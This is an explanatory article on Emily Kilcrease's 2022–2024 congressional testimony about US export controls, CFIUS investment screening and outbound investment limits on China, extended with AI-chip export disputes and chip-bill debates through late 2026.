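# Emily Kilcrease's congressional testimony on export controls, investment screening and technology competition with China

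## Who Emily Kilcrease is, and the hearings at which Kilcrease testified

Emily Kilcrease is an American specialist in economic security, or policy on the national security risks of trade and investment. Between 2022 and 2024 she testified to a Senate committee, a House subcommittee and a congressional advisory commission on how the United States could limit China's access to technology with military uses. She argued for restricting a narrow set of exports and investments while leaving much other business with China unrestricted. She also argued for persuading allies to adopt the same rules, because foreign suppliers eventually replace American firms when only those firms have to stop selling. She wanted the government to check whether its restrictions worked, which she thought it was badly equipped to do.

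### Career and point of view

Kilcrease works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank, where she runs the program on energy, economics and security. She previously spent years working on the same issues in government, starting with trade and environment policy at the Department of the Interior, according to *Emily Kilcrease*, a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. At the Department of Commerce, she oversaw the department's work on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-chaired body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. She then served as a director for international trade, investment and development on the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

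Her last government post was deputy assistant US trade representative for investment. At the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, Kilcrease worked on the "Phase One" trade agreement with China and on CFIUS. She also took a lead role in drafting the regulations that carried out a 2018 reform of CFIUS, particularly those on critical technology and sensitive personal data. Kilcrease (2024) was therefore judging rules she had helped to write when she told senators, in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, that CFIUS was "generally functioning well". Her background gives her close knowledge of the rules' limits, as well as some stake in how they are perceived.

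In *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* (2024), testimony published by CNAS, Kilcrease said she had spent her career in national security roles, but "always from the perspective of an economic agency". She said this experience taught her that open markets and open capital flows are themselves a strategic advantage for the United States. This leads to a presumption in favour of commerce, under which a proposed restriction has to address an identifiable security risk, not just a general wish to do less business with China.

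Kilcrease testified in a personal capacity. The think tank CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and says it does no lobbying, so the recommendations are her own. She had left government before the first hearing and was not speaking for any administration.

### Three routes to a chip, and three tools

A Chinese company that wants advanced chip technology can turn to the United States in three ways. It can buy the chips, the machines that make them or the software for designing them. It can buy into an American firm that has the technology. Or it can take American investment and build its own. The United States has a different legal tool for each route.

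Export controls, which apply to the purchase, are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether the Chinese company gets its machine can depend on the type of machine, its intended use and the company's identity. A machine that raises no concern in a car-parts factory may need a licence when the buyer supplies the Chinese military.

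If the company tries to buy into an American chip firm instead, CFIUS can review the deal. It can let the investment through, attach conditions to reduce the risk, or recommend that the president block it. For a long time CFIUS could review only investments that gave the foreign buyer control of the American business, which left out most venture capital. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) let it review some smaller stakes too, such as those that come with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Congress passed FIRRMA together with the Export Control Reform Act, and the export control lists largely determine which technology firms count as sensitive under FIRRMA when a foreigner takes a minority stake.

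Neither law does much about American investment in Chinese companies. An American venture capital firm that backs a Chinese chip start-up may send no controlled item to China, and no foreigner acquires any part of an American business. Yet the start-up may get more than money. CNAS's *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers* (2024), the text of Kilcrease's House testimony, gives the example of a chip factory. Its operators need technical knowledge, which export controls can cover. They also have to manage complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and find a commercial strategy in a very difficult market, and experienced American investors can help with all three. Kilcrease calls investment that brings this sort of help "smart money". She wanted Congress to establish outbound investment controls in law. These controls require US investors to report certain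 investments in a foreign country, or prohibit those investments.

In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kilcrease (2023) reported that new Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021, while the accumulated stock of US direct investment in China rose from $60 billion in 2013 to $118 billion in 2021. These figures help explain why attention was moving towards outbound investment, but they cover every industry and so don't measure the security risk.

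### The hearings

Written testimony is the prepared statement that a witness submits for the record of a hearing. The witness usually summarises it aloud and then takes questions, some of which can be answered in writing afterwards. The record of Kilcrease's first appearance, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Challenging China's Trade Practices* (2022), includes a set of her responses after the main proceedings. Testimony is advisory, and the body holding the hearing helps decide what it covers. The Senate committee asked Kilcrease to discuss all three tools, while the House subcommittee wanted to hear about US investment abroad.

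| Date | Body | Hearing title | Subject of Kilcrease's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2022 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Challenging China's Trade Practices: Promoting Interests of U.S. Workers, Farmers, Producers, and Innovators | Export controls, investment screening and coordination with allies |
| 13 April 2023 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies | Investment controls in both directions |
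| 18 January 2024 | Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | National Security Challenges: Outpacing China in Emerging Technology | All three tools, and the agencies that run them |
| 30 January 2024 | House Financial Services Committee (national security subcommittee) | Better Investment Barriers: Strengthening CCP Sanctions and Exploring Alternatives to Bureaucratic Regimes | US investment in China |
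| 23 May 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field | US investment in China, within a wider strategy |

Two of the three bodies, Senate Banking and House Financial Services, are legislative committees, which can write bills and send them towards a vote. Congress created the third, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), in October 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade and economic ties with China, report every year and recommend legislation or executive action. The Commission cannot advance bills or issue regulations, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations.

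The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendations can still be influential. Harrell (2024), in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell*, prepared for the same May 2024 hearing, called the Commission "instrumental" in recommending export controls and investment restrictions. Its recommendations are also fairly easy to trace to hearings. The Commission's *Recommendations* include a dedicated office to oversee American investment in countries of concern. This proposal comes from a report chapter with the same title as the May 2024 hearing. Kilcrease had also asked for a new office. The Commission went further in one respect, because it also wanted investors to report passive investments, while she had concentrated on smart money.

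The Senate testimony is the broadest of the five. Kilcrease opened it with a criticism that covered all three tools, telling the committee that the United States had no economic security strategy. The Defense Department had published a strategy for the defence industry and the Treasury had one for sanctions, while Commerce was reportedly preparing another. None of them defined the economic relationship with China that the government was trying to reach. She wrote that what passed for strategy tended to be "a greatest hits list" of existing programs. She asked Congress to require an economic security strategy with measurable plans and to fund full-time planners in the economic agencies, where daily crises usually crowd out longer-term work.

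She used chips as an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Washington had restricted China's access to the technology it needs for advanced chips and had subsidised chip production at home, and she thought both steps made sense. But they also gave China a reason to invest heavily in older kinds of chip, and the United States was not ready for a surge of cheap imports. More export controls would hardly help, because China already knows how to make those chips.

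### The April 2022 testimony and the case for working with allies

Kilcrease had set out her ideas on allies two years earlier in *Challenging China's Trade Practices* (2022), her first testimony to the Commission. She began by arguing that negotiation had failed. China had repeatedly promised, including in the Phase One Agreement, to stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for market access. She argued that these promises changed little because governments often learn of a violation only if the company complains, and companies that complain risk retaliation. That left the United States relying on defensive tools such as export controls and investment screening.

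Kilcrease acknowledged that those tools have limits. An export control determines whether a technology may go to China, but it doesn't govern the price or whether the seller agreed freely. Forced technology transfer typically involves technology that a company may lawfully export, and the complaint is about the terms of the deal. Kilcrease warned that the government would risk plain protectionism if it kept broadening its definition of national security to cover such complaints.

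The larger problem was that American controls work poorly alone. Kilcrease later gave the standard example of satellite technology in her Senate testimony. The United States restricted exports, Europe did not, and European firms helped China advance its satellite technology. American firms lost revenue, and the restrictions had little effect on what China could build. Money is even harder to control because an investor can route it through another country.

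In 2022 Kilcrease thought the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for agreeing on dual-use export controls, was no longer sufficient. Its founding terms rule out measures directed at any particular state. It covers technologies with recognised military and civilian uses, which makes it hard to list an emerging technology whose uses nobody yet knows. It also works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

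She proposed that a small group of like-minded governments form a new regime alongside Wassenaar. It would include at least the European Union, Japan and the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Members could target controls at a named country. They could also use controls to protect human rights or to keep a lead in technologies that matter to their security, which goes well beyond the traditional purpose of preventing a build-up of weapons. To keep the controls effective, members would adopt common licensing policies or "no undercut" rules, under which one member does not approve a sale that another has refused.

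For each technology they controlled, the regime's members could also decide whether to bar their investors from financing its development in countries of concern. Kilcrease saw this as a fourth prong for export controls, which already restrict listed items, particular uses and particular buyers. She did not expect most countries to accept a broad screening system for outbound investment, which she called "likely a bridge too far". On foreign investment into their own economies, the members would share analysis and agree on which technologies mattered, but each government would still decide its own cases.

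Her best evidence that such coordination could work was the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had begun less than two months before the hearing. The EU had imposed export controls much like those of the United States, and officials could move quickly because they already knew each other from the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum set up the year before. The United States exempted countries with similar controls from its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

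The Russian case has only limited application to China, on the facts Kilcrease laid out. The EU had acted under its sanctions powers, in response to a war in a neighbouring country. Outside sanctions, it had no equivalent of the US Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports are restricted. China was the largest trading partner of the EU and of most countries in the Indo-Pacific, many of which did not want to choose sides. Kilcrease acknowledged that controls as broad as those on Russia might be politically unacceptable without an active war.

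By January 2024, Kilcrease was less attached to the idea of a new regime. She told the Senate that key partners doubted whether new formal regimes were viable, and she listed a new regime as one option among several. Another was to help allies strengthen their own laws so that small coalitions could form when needed, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had recently done over chipmaking equipment. She said the right approach was whichever one could win broad support.

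She returned to the theme on 5 May 2026, before USTR rather than Congress. USTR was using Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows action against unfair foreign trade practices, to investigate "structural excess capacity", the ability of a country's factories to produce far more than its own market will buy. In CNAS's *USTR Hearing on Section 301 Investigations into Structural Excess Capacity* (2026), Kilcrease pointed out that the US trade deficit with China in 2025 was the lowest since China joined the World Trade Organization, while China's surplus with the world reached a record. American tariffs had mostly diverted Chinese goods to other markets.

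She again used the example of the older chips she had warned the Senate about. China's share of the world's capacity to make them had doubled in recent years, and China accounted for more than half of the planned expansion. She proposed binding agreements among close partners, with low or no US tariffs on critical goods from members and common tariffs on the same goods from China. This tool differed from those in her congressional testimony, but she argued, much as she had in 2022, that a barrier around the American market alone leaves China free to sell everywhere else.

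## Export controls: budgets, lists and checks on whether they work

Kilcrease told the Senate in January 2024 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had enough legal power over exports. She thought it lacked money and a regular way of finding out whether its controls worked. Both mattered more now that the government was using export controls for much more ambitious purposes.

### From military buyers to a whole country

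After the Cold War, dual-use controls covered items with some identifiable connection to making or using weapons. Exporters could often sell a sensitive machine to a commercial customer in China but not to a military one.

Treating civilian and military buyers differently only works if officials can tell them apart. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes this difficult because it merges the two spheres so that the armed forces can draw on the whole economy, including commercial work on chips, AI and quantum computing. Even a buyer that is truthful about its own commercial plans may tell a licensing officer little about where the technology will end up.

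On 7 October 2022 BIS stopped trying to separate civilian from military use for advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and supercomputing. The new controls bar items above set technical thresholds from going to China, whoever the buyer is. Kilcrease called the implication stark: the United States was now treating China's progress in these fields as a security risk in itself, even where the use was civilian. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the aim was to keep "as large a lead as possible".

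Kilcrease wanted to know how far country-wide controls would spread. The Biden administration had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on few technologies, but it seemed to be considering controls on cloud computing and quantum technology as well. She suggested that Congress press for guidance on which sectors were suitable for country-wide controls. Allies would want that guidance before adopting similar rules, and the American controls could not last unless they did. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted their own advanced chipmaking equipment, but many other partners were sceptical. If those partners stayed out, their firms could keep supplying China after American firms had to stop, as European firms had done with satellites.

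### The foreign direct product rule and Huawei

Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave the United States. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the most advanced chips and can ship them to China without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule is meant to cover such shipments.

If a Taiwanese factory uses an American machine to make a chip, a foreign direct product rule can bring the chip under US export law even if it contains no American parts. There are several of these rules, each written for particular products or buyers. A separate "de minimis" rule deals with foreign goods that contain American components.

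BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List in May 2019, but companies could still sell it most foreign-made commercial goods from outside the United States. In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule in a new way, writing a version specifically for Huawei. It prohibited selling Huawei any chip made with American tools or American chip-design software, wherever the chip was made. Virtually all chips are made with one or the other, so Huawei lost most of its chip supply.

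Kilcrease observed that governments tend to use a tool once they have it. The United States later applied similar rules to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and to China in the October 2022 controls.

Then in late 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip (a smaller number generally means a more advanced generation). Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chip, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it. Kilcrease took the phone as a sign that Huawei had responded to the controls by investing in its own chip capacity, "with some degree of success". The phone is limited evidence, because it shows that SMIC could make such a chip but not how many it could make, at what cost, or how much Huawei would have invested without the rule.

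Kilcrease also said the rule is very hard to enforce, because investigators have to track an ordinary commercial item that one foreign company made, with no American content, and sold to another. Russia, she said, was still obtaining a worrying number of Western chips. She added that close allies resent having American law applied in their own jurisdictions.

Finally, Kilcrease questioned whether the rule would keep working. It applies only while foreign factories use American tools, and a factory that wants to sell freely can legally switch to Dutch or Japanese ones. American toolmakers would then lose customers well beyond China. She expected the switch to take years because the technology is so complex, and she wanted the government to project both short-term and long-term effects. The rule could appear effective in its first few years even if factories were already planning to switch.

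### Money, lists and measurement

BIS had a budget of $101 million in 2012, or about $133 million after adjusting for inflation. Its 2023 budget was $191 million, more than 40 percent higher even after inflation, and the administration requested $222 million for 2024. These totals don't support Gina Raimondo's statement to Congress, when she was commerce secretary, that the bureau's budget was the same as a decade earlier.

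Kilcrease said BIS had spent much of the increase on new work, such as regulating imports of information technology, and on mandatory pay rises. She did not calculate how much was left for export controls, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The growth in workload is clearer, with licence applications peaking near 40,000 in 2020, compared with roughly 24,000 to 31,000 a year in 2014 and 2015. One official joked that Russia, China and everything else each took up 100 percent of the staff's time.

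Kilcrease thought export controls needed new methods as well as more money. She pointed to a proposal from CNAS researchers to spend $10–12 million on a registry of AI chips with random checks. She also pointed to a proposal from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, to spend about $45 million on modernising analysis and enforcement. She suggested that Congress also consider mechanisms built into advanced AI chips to track where they are deployed.

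Kilcrease doubted that the Commerce Control List, the BIS list of civilian items with military uses, still reflected the technologies that mattered most. AI, for example, had few controls beyond those on chips. She proposed that Congress order a review of the whole list, set a deadline for a plan to update it, and consider making such reviews regular. BIS would compare the list with the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies and check whether suppliers in other countries already sold the same items. Because companies know their products best but have an interest in the outcome, she wanted BIS to draw on intelligence agencies and independent analysts as well, including people who read Chinese.

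Even with an updated list, the government would not know whether a control was working. The Treasury had an office to assess the economic effects of its sanctions, but export controls and investment screening had nothing comparable. Kilcrease proposed evaluation offices at Commerce and the Treasury to examine how well restrictions worked and how much they hurt American competitiveness. If a control hurt American firms but was still necessary, the findings could help the government decide how to support them.

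She thought the government should prioritize evaluating the foreign direct product rules. It needed to know whether Chinese firms were still getting chips illegally, whether the rules had accelerated China's own chip industry, and whether factories elsewhere were dropping American tools. The answers can conflict, because a rule might cut Huawei's supply sharply in its first year and still leave China with a stronger chip industry ten years later.

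Outside researchers can do little of this work. Exporters must report every shipment to China of an item on the Commerce Control List, but BIS publishes very little of the data. Researchers instead use tariff codes, which do not correspond neatly to export control categories. In one of her more modest requests, Kilcrease asked for a study of whether BIS could release much more of the data without revealing business secrets. Such a release would have let others test the government's claims.

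Kilcrease also proposed strategic planners and a single economic security strategy, because the economic agencies did almost no planning for a crisis with China, even though economic measures would almost certainly be part of the American response. She wanted planning within those agencies, jointly with the defence community, and with allies. Such planners might have anticipated that restrictions on advanced chips would give China more reason to invest in older ones.

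The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 annual report called for a consolidated economic statecraft body. This was a larger reorganisation than Kilcrease had proposed, since she had mostly asked for new staff and offices inside the existing departments. A single body could reduce the divisions she criticised between agencies, but it would still need dedicated staff to check results.

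### AI chip sales to China since 2025

The most contested export control decisions since the testimony have concerned AI chips, especially those of Nvidia, the American market leader. In April 2025 the Trump administration made Nvidia stop selling its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. By December the administration had changed direction, and President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-most advanced AI chip, in return for a 25 percent payment to the government, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

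Officials now consider H200 sales case by case, whereas the October 2022 approach used a technical threshold to avoid judging individual sales. The payment does not change what the chips can do in China.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling more chips would serve American interests better. *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, a Washington Post opinion article, summarises the reasoning that sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips and deny Huawei the customers it needs to improve its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had gone further in May 2025 and called export control "a failure", as Dyos reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (2025). Huang had a commercial interest, but the argument does not depend on it. If Chinese firms can soon make good enough chips in large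 numbers, a ban costs American companies revenue and helps their competitors grow.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, rejected that condition. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China lacked access to advanced chips and could not make them at scale, and that this was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI (Pottinger 2026). On this view, every advanced chip sold to China eases the shortage. MeriTalk reported that he urged Congress to reverse the decision on chip sales and to press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls in full.

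The Huawei phone gives Sacks's side some support, because it suggests that a company cut off from foreign chips will put more money into domestic ones. But American sales can hardly keep China dependent and hold back Huawei if Beijing limits them to protect its own industry. China has both approved and restricted imports of the chips, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

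Smuggling makes it harder to judge either argument. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China, according to Reuters (2026). David Feith, another former Trump official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent cases suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Feith (2026) used this to argue for stronger rules and tighter enforcement. But if Chinese AI companies are making progress with smuggled American chips, their progress does not show that China can manage without them, and may only show that BIS is failing to stop the smuggling. Kilcrease wanted an evaluation office to study this sort of question.

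### The chip bills and the Nvidia scandal

Congress first tried to tighten the rules through the annual defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators dropped it from the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the three bills that followed in 2026.

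The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies that use restricted chips remotely in foreign data centres. Controls on shipments alone would not stop these companies, because they can get the computing power without importing chips.

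The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking advanced AI chips abroad, either by locating them or by checking inventories. This is similar to the chip registry and on-chip tracking that Kilcrease raised in 2024, and it addresses enforcement more directly than another sales ban would.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. The bill shares Kilcrease's goal of matching controls among the countries that make the equipment, but it would pursue that goal by setting a deadline and applying American law abroad. She had said allies resented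 the foreign direct product rule for applying American law in this way.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, announced in July 2026 that the Senate's defence bill included AI OVERWATCH, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing objected to including the three measures and called them a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

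A scandal at Nvidia then gave the bills new momentum. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair. Press reports identified the other person as an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, whom the US government believes spied for China. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp 2026) described demands from both parties for an investigation and for tougher chip controls in the defence bill. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. In a statement to Congress, reported in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc 2026), Huang denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China and said he did not believe any sensitive data had passed to the executive. The tone was far from that of his remarks in 2025.

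Kilcrease and her colleague Vivek Chilukuri responded to the resignation that month in an article for CNAS, *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*, which was aimed at lawmakers, as her testimony had been. Others drew opposite lessons from the affair. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warned that sweeping restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese rivals, and preferred targeted enforcement. Castro has a point, because an alleged spy's access to a chief executive is a good reason to investigate Nvidia and its customers but weak evidence on whether a broader sales ban would slow China down.

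On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. After the hearing, it was still unclear how many chips had reached China and by what routes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed the same day to attach all three bills to the defence package. His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, but the bills were not yet law in early December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected Trump to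 sign almost anything in the defence bill to get its military spending and money for the war with Iran. The bills' main provisions would restrict and track chips, but would not create the evaluation offices or the regular list reviews that Kilcrease had requested.

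## Foreign investment in US companies: the gap around AI start-ups

Kilcrease thought FIRRMA's reliance on export control lists left some AI start-ups unprotected, because the lists covered little of AI beyond chips. She wanted Congress to let CFIUS review more minority stakes in such companies and to relieve the committee of other work.

### How CFIUS handles a deal

Most companies can choose whether to tell CFIUS about a foreign investment. Kilcrease said this generally worked well because clearance gives investors a "safe harbor" from further review. If they don't file, CFIUS can still open a review after the investment is made.

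The companies can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a much more detailed notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, and CFIUS can add a 45-day investigation. If CFIUS needs more time, the companies can withdraw and refile the notice, which restarts the review period.

Officials consider the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business, and the consequences for national security. Brian Reissaus, the senior career official for CFIUS from 2018 to 2023, testified at a July 2025 hearing that the law requires credible evidence on all three (House Committee on Financial Services, *U.S. Policy on Investment Security*, 2025).

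If CFIUS finds a risk that no other law adequately addresses, it can negotiate or impose conditions in a mitigation agreement, such as limits on the investor's access to certain technical information. It rarely recommends that the president block a deal. Representative Joyce Beatty told the July 2025 hearing that it had done so only 10 times, a count that leaves out deals companies abandoned because they expected them to be blocked.

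FIRRMA introduced reviews of non-controlling stakes, but only in American businesses involved in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These reviews do not cover purely passive investments. FIRRMA also made filing compulsory for some deals. For example, a company must file if it makes a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor.

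The law also let CFIUS review property purchases near sensitive military sites, and it created a short filing called a declaration. Qualified investors from a few close allies are exempt from the new reviews of property purchases and non-controlling stakes, but CFIUS can still review deals that give them control.

### The Chinese fund and the AI start-up

Suppose a Chinese venture fund buys a minority stake in an American AI start-up and gets a board seat. The start-up trains AI models but does not make chips, and no export control covers its technology. If the fund were buying control, CFIUS could review the deal regardless of what the start-up made. It can review a minority stake like this one only if the start-up belongs to one of FIRRMA's three categories.

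An AI start-up with no technology on an export control list does not count as a critical technology business, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction unless the start-up qualifies through infrastructure or personal data. Kilcrease used a similar example in April 2023 but did not discuss those other two routes, which make the gap somewhat narrower than her example suggests.

Kilcrease estimated that Chinese venture investors had taken part in funding rounds worth over $2 billion for American AI companies since FIRRMA passed. That figure includes money from every investor in those rounds, so the Chinese share could be much smaller. She also acknowledged that the data did not show how sensitive the companies were. The estimate therefore shows that Chinese investors were still active in the sector, but not how many deals posed a risk.

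### What an investor can do that a customer cannot

Kilcrease generally wanted export controls and investment screening to cover the same technologies. If a technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, it makes little difference whether a foreign company buys the product or invests in its manufacturer. A shared list of technologies is also easier for companies to follow, and officials don't have to assess the same technology twice.

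Kilcrease thought AI was a partial exception because export controls can cover some of its inputs more easily than others. Computing power is the easiest to cover because officials have long experience writing technical thresholds for chips. Training data is harder because developers had mostly used public material. The work of the engineers who develop and train the models is the hardest.

Kilcrease did not rule out export controls on models above a certain level of computing power, but she saw two practical problems. Anyone with an internet connection can copy an openly released model. American export rules also exempt unclassified software and technology published without restriction, so an open model might be exempt.

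This argument was weaker than Kilcrease made it sound. She wrote that many, if not all, of the most powerful models were meant to be open source, but a month earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading model, and kept it closed. A government can at least try to control exports of a closed model, because the developer decides who gets a copy.

Kilcrease's argument about corporate governance does not depend on open release. An export rule governs whether technology leaves a company, but she said it "cannot tell an AI company which values to have". An investor with a board seat can influence those choices. For instance, the investor might discourage a start-up from adopting voluntary safety standards, even if no controlled technology leaves the country.

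Kilcrease emphasized this argument more when she spoke to the Senate in January 2024. She was concerned that people might misuse frontier AI systems, which are among the most capable general-purpose systems, for cyberattacks or to develop new toxins. How a company guards against such misuse depends heavily on its leaders, so she wanted CFIUS to be able to examine a foreign investor's influence over them, whether or not the company's technology was subject to export controls.

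A foreign investor could plausibly weaken an AI company's safety practices, but Kilcrease gave no example of this happening. An American investor seeking quick profits could apply the same pressure, and CFIUS could not intervene. Safety rules for all AI companies would cover both cases. CFIUS would still have a role where the danger was specific to the foreign investor, as with a fund acting for the Chinese government.

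Kilcrease's proposal would let CFIUS review the start-up deal, but CFIUS would still need credible evidence of a risk to justify stopping it. She acknowledged that such evidence is hard to establish for emerging technologies, because officials have to judge uses that do not exist yet.

### Who should write the list

In April 2023 Kilcrease proposed letting the Commerce Department list a technology for investment purposes only. CFIUS could then review minority stakes in companies that worked on the technology, and those companies could still export it without new restrictions. Congress would have to amend both the Export Control Reform Act and FIRRMA.

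Kilcrease called this listing a backstop for occasional use, and she did not want Commerce to have to fill a new list. It would apply only to investors from a few high-risk countries, such as those under an American arms embargo. She expected that most technologies worrying enough for CFIUS would also deserve ordinary export controls.

By January 2024 Kilcrease was proposing that CFIUS now define which technologies to cover. Congress would create a category called "technologies controlled for investment purposes" and give CFIUS one year to define it in regulations. CFIUS would have to consider everything on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies. Kilcrease also wanted Congress to direct CFIUS to consider how an investor might influence the use of a technology. The new powers would still apply only to investors from competitor nations.

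The later version fits the governance argument better, because CFIUS would choose technologies with investment risks in mind. It also sets a deadline, whereas Commerce could have left its new power unused. But it would probably produce a longer list. Kilcrease had said in 2023 that the White House list lacked the technical detail needed for investment rules, so CFIUS would have had a lot to draft within a year. A vague category would leave start-ups unsure whether they had to file.

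Cordell Hull (2023), a former acting head of BIS who testified alongside Kilcrease, also wanted to loosen the link with export controls. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Kilcrease told the commissioners that she and Hull had independently reached "a very similar recommendation". Hull argued that export lists change too slowly, partly because the United States prefers to agree on controls with other countries first.

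Unlike Kilcrease, Hull wanted companies in certain sensitive sectors to notify CFIUS of foreign investments wherever the investor was based, because Chinese investors can hide behind complicated ownership structures. He suggested short declarations to limit the burden. His rule would be harder to evade than Kilcrease's, but it would require filings from many investors in Japan, Canada and Europe who posed no threat.

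The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further than either witness in its annual report. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a section of that report that draws on the April hearing, recommended letting CFIUS review investments that could harm American competitiveness or help a foreign country become technologically self-sufficient. These would include investments that give "privileged access to expertise", a phrase Kilcrease had also used in her testimony.

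Despite the shared wording, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2023 Report to Congress* (2023) did not adopt Kilcrease's limited Commerce listing. The Commission wanted CFIUS to cover technologies prioritised in China's industrial plans and American firms that had received government funding for critical projects. A competitiveness test comes close to the protectionism she had warned against in 2022. All 12 commissioners approved the full report, but Congress did not have to act on it.

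In December 2023, the House select committee on competition with China published its own proposals for CFIUS (Daly, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *House Select Committee on the CCP Releases Report Proposing Changes to CFIUS*). When Kilcrease later testified before the Senate, she joined an existing debate over how far to expand CFIUS's powers.

### More cases for a busy committee

CFIUS reviewed 229 notices in 2018, 272 notices and 164 declarations in 2021, and 286 notices and 154 declarations in 2022. Kilcrease described the later totals as roughly double the number before FIRRMA. The total did nearly double, but much of the increase came from declarations, which take less work, and notices rose by only about 25 percent between 2018 and 2022.

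Other figures suggest that the cases were also getting harder. Companies withdrew and refiled 63 notices in 2021, compared with 8 in 2015, which usually happens when a review needs more time. CFIUS also adopted 41 mitigation agreements for deals filed in 2022, the most since FIRRMA. Filings fell in 2023, to 233 notices and 109 declarations, but CFIUS still described a "significant caseload" in its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year and reported four penalties.

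Delay can hurt a start-up that needs money quickly, and an investor may choose a company that does not have to file. Reissaus told the House subcommittee that Chinese investment in the United States had become negligible, so any expansion of jurisdiction would mostly affect harmless investors. A broader jurisdiction could also leave officials with less time for each deal. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who had worked with Kilcrease on outbound investment, urged Congress at the same hearing not to expand CFIUS to cover "broad national interest concerns".

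These objections apply more strongly to Hull's plan and the Commission's than to Kilcrease's, which would cover only a few countries. Hers could still affect allied investors if a European fund had Chinese backers and its lawyers were unsure whether the rule applied. Chinese direct investment is low, but direct investment statistics generally leave out stakes below 10 percent, and a small venture stake can still come with a board seat.

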